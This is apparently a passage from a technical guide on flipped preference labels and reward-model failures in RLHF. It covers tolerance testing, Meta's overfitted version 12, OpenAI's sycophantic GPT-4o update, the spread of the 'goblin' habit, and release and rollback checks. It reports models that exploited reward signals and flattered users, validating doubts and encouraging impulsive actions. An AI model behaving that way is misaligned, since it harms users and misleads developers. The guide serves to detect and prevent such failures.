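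These results may make PPO look safer than it is. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training settings, which can hide damage that appears later in a run. The tasks also measure skills, so a language model could become ruder or more flattering without its score falling. In a flip-injection test, the developer should choose the checkpoint and settings beforehand and also test for rudeness and flattery.

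The base model has to stay the same too. Reward models built on a different version of Llama from the language model being trained had some of the highest benchmark scores, 69 to 73, but raised the language model's score to only 54.5 to 56.4. If a refresh changes both the reward model's base and its data, the developer could easily blame the labels for a drop that the new base caused.

### Reading a tolerance figure

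The developer should choose the largest acceptable drop in accuracy before seeing the results. The tolerance is the highest tested rate of flipped labels at which the drop, including its uncertainty, stays within that limit. Suppose the limit is 2 points and each measured drop is uncertain by 1 point either way. If accuracy falls by 0.6 points with 10% of labels flipped and by 1.4 points with 20%, the tolerance is 10%, because the true drop at 20% could be as large as 2.4 points.

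This number is hard to interpret without the kind of flip, the metric and the retraining policy. If the pipeline trains on eight equal batches, flipping 40% of the labels in the newest batch changes only 5% of the training labels. If it trains only on the newest batch, the same flips change 40%. A complete statement might read: "We flipped 10% of the newest batch at random, in addition to existing errors, and retrained from the base model on all eight batches. Accuracy on the consensus set fell by less than 2 points." The results for whole annotators and whole slices need separate statements, and the one for slices should use accuracy in the worst slice.

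The words "in addition to existing errors" matter because the copy with 0% added flips isn't clean. If a share η₀ of labels was already wrong and the developer flips a further share m at random, small margins shrink by

(1 − 2η₀)(1 − 2m).

The second factor does not depend on η₀, so the shrinkage during the test cannot show how many labels were wrong to begin with. Shen and colleagues suggest that datasets whose predictions move towards 0.5 faster probably had noisier labels. That may be true of their datasets, but this formula gives no reason to expect it when margins are small.

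A test that stops after one retraining also misses the feedback between refreshes. To include that feedback, the developer can generate the next batch of answers with the language model trained on flipped labels, collect honest comparisons of those answers, and check whether the next reward model recovers.

### Meta's version 12

Meta tests each new version of its social chat model on a random group of users for seven days. It measures engagement breadth, which is how regularly people use the product, and engagement depth, which is how much they use it if they use it at all. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%.

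Meta's reward models gave very different results. A new version's win rate is the share of prompts on which these models score its reply above the old version's. On user traffic, successful versions typically had win rates of 50% to 65%, but version 12 reached 70.7%. On internal traffic, which comes from people testing the model for Meta, version 12's win rate was 43.7%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chat model towards replies on which the reward model was unreliable, and that it had overfitted to user traffic. They now treat a very high win rate, or a large gap between the two, as a warning. They keep win rates below 65% and aim for 60%, though their paper elsewhere gives the limit as 70%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed below 65%, and engagement rose again.

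The 65% limit is based on one bad release out of eight, and Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data mix at about the same time, so the number isn't a reliable guide for other developers. The gap between the two win rates is more useful, and a developer can measure it before any user sees the new model. The gap can reveal a problem only if the two measurements have different weaknesses. If both reward models had learned from the same flipped labels, both win rates could rise together.

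Nobody has shown that flipped labels caused the failure of version 12, and unwanted behavior can also come from sources other than the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chat model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A developer who finds new unwanted behavior after a refresh should check the training prompts as well as the labels.

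After version 12, Meta also decided that reinforcement learning should not directly use models that predict user reactions. It had found that thumbs-up clicks, like heart reactions, often come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Meta now uses these models only to help rank answers for rejection sampling.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with thumbs-up clicks. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

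OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can reverse which of two answers gets the higher combined reward, even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the reward from clicks scores it 2 points above. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is 0.2 points ahead. Testing each reward model separately would not reveal the reversal, so a developer also has to test the combined reward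 that training uses.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company chose the positive results over the testers' doubts and launched the model.

By Sunday, April 27, it was clear this had been a mistake. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

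The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both depended on what users liked at the time, so they shared a bias. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. A release test needs at least one measure that the suspect signal didn't influence, such as experts' judgments of whether answers are honest. Testers also need the power to stop a release, and OpenAI has since said it will block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

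OpenAI did not report that flipped labels contributed. A thumbs-up on a flattering answer may accurately record the user's reaction, and correcting accidental clicks would not have removed the preference for flattery.

### Records of where each label came from

A wrong reward is much easier to trace if every label has a recorded history. A useful record includes the annotator, the supplier, the date, the version of the instructions, the models that wrote the two answers, and the order in which the answers appeared on screen. It also includes the original choice and the version of every script that processed it. With the original choices, a developer can fix a faulty script and rebuild the training file without guessing which labels the script reversed.

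The records also have to cover how the reward model's scores were used. The developer may have used them to select answers for rejection sampling, choose prompts or filter other datasets, and the resulting data can preserve the model's mistakes after the developer replaces it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Investigators found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it. When they compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

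The habit also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI found many creature words in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, and explains that reusing rewarded outputs as training data can reinforce such a habit. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. The effects of a batch of inverted labels could spread the same way, although this case didn't involve flipped labels either.

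### Checks at release and rollback

Once the gold items have passed through the whole pipeline, the developer can remove them from the training data and use them to test the new reward model. As a last check, the reinforcement learning program should score the same pairs with the exact reward it will use in training. This would catch a reversal that happens after the reward model produces its score, like OpenAI's sign error in 2019.

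The new reward model and the previous one should also score the same fixed set of pairs. The developer can take the pairs on which the two models prefer different answers, group them by slice, and have people read those with the largest changes, without telling them which model preferred which answer. Some changes are intended, and others come from chance. Retraining the previous model with a different random seed shows how many to expect from chance. A slice with far more changes than the others needs an explanation before release.

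If a fault gets through, the developer has to restore earlier versions of both the reward model and the language model trained on it. Otherwise, either the language model that people are using will keep its bad behaviour, or the faulty reward model will reintroduce that behaviour in the next training run. The suspect batch and anything the faulty reward model selected should stay out of training until someone has checked them. Honest comparisons of the faulty model's answers are still useful for the next refresh.

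A fast update cycle makes it harder to find a safe version to restore. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. At one update every five hours, the fastest pace Jackson and colleagues describe for Cursor's coding model, a developer would have released about 14 more versions in that time. Keeping only the previous version would therefore not be enough. The developer needs to store older versions of both models, with the data and code that produced them, and to practise restoring them before an emergency.
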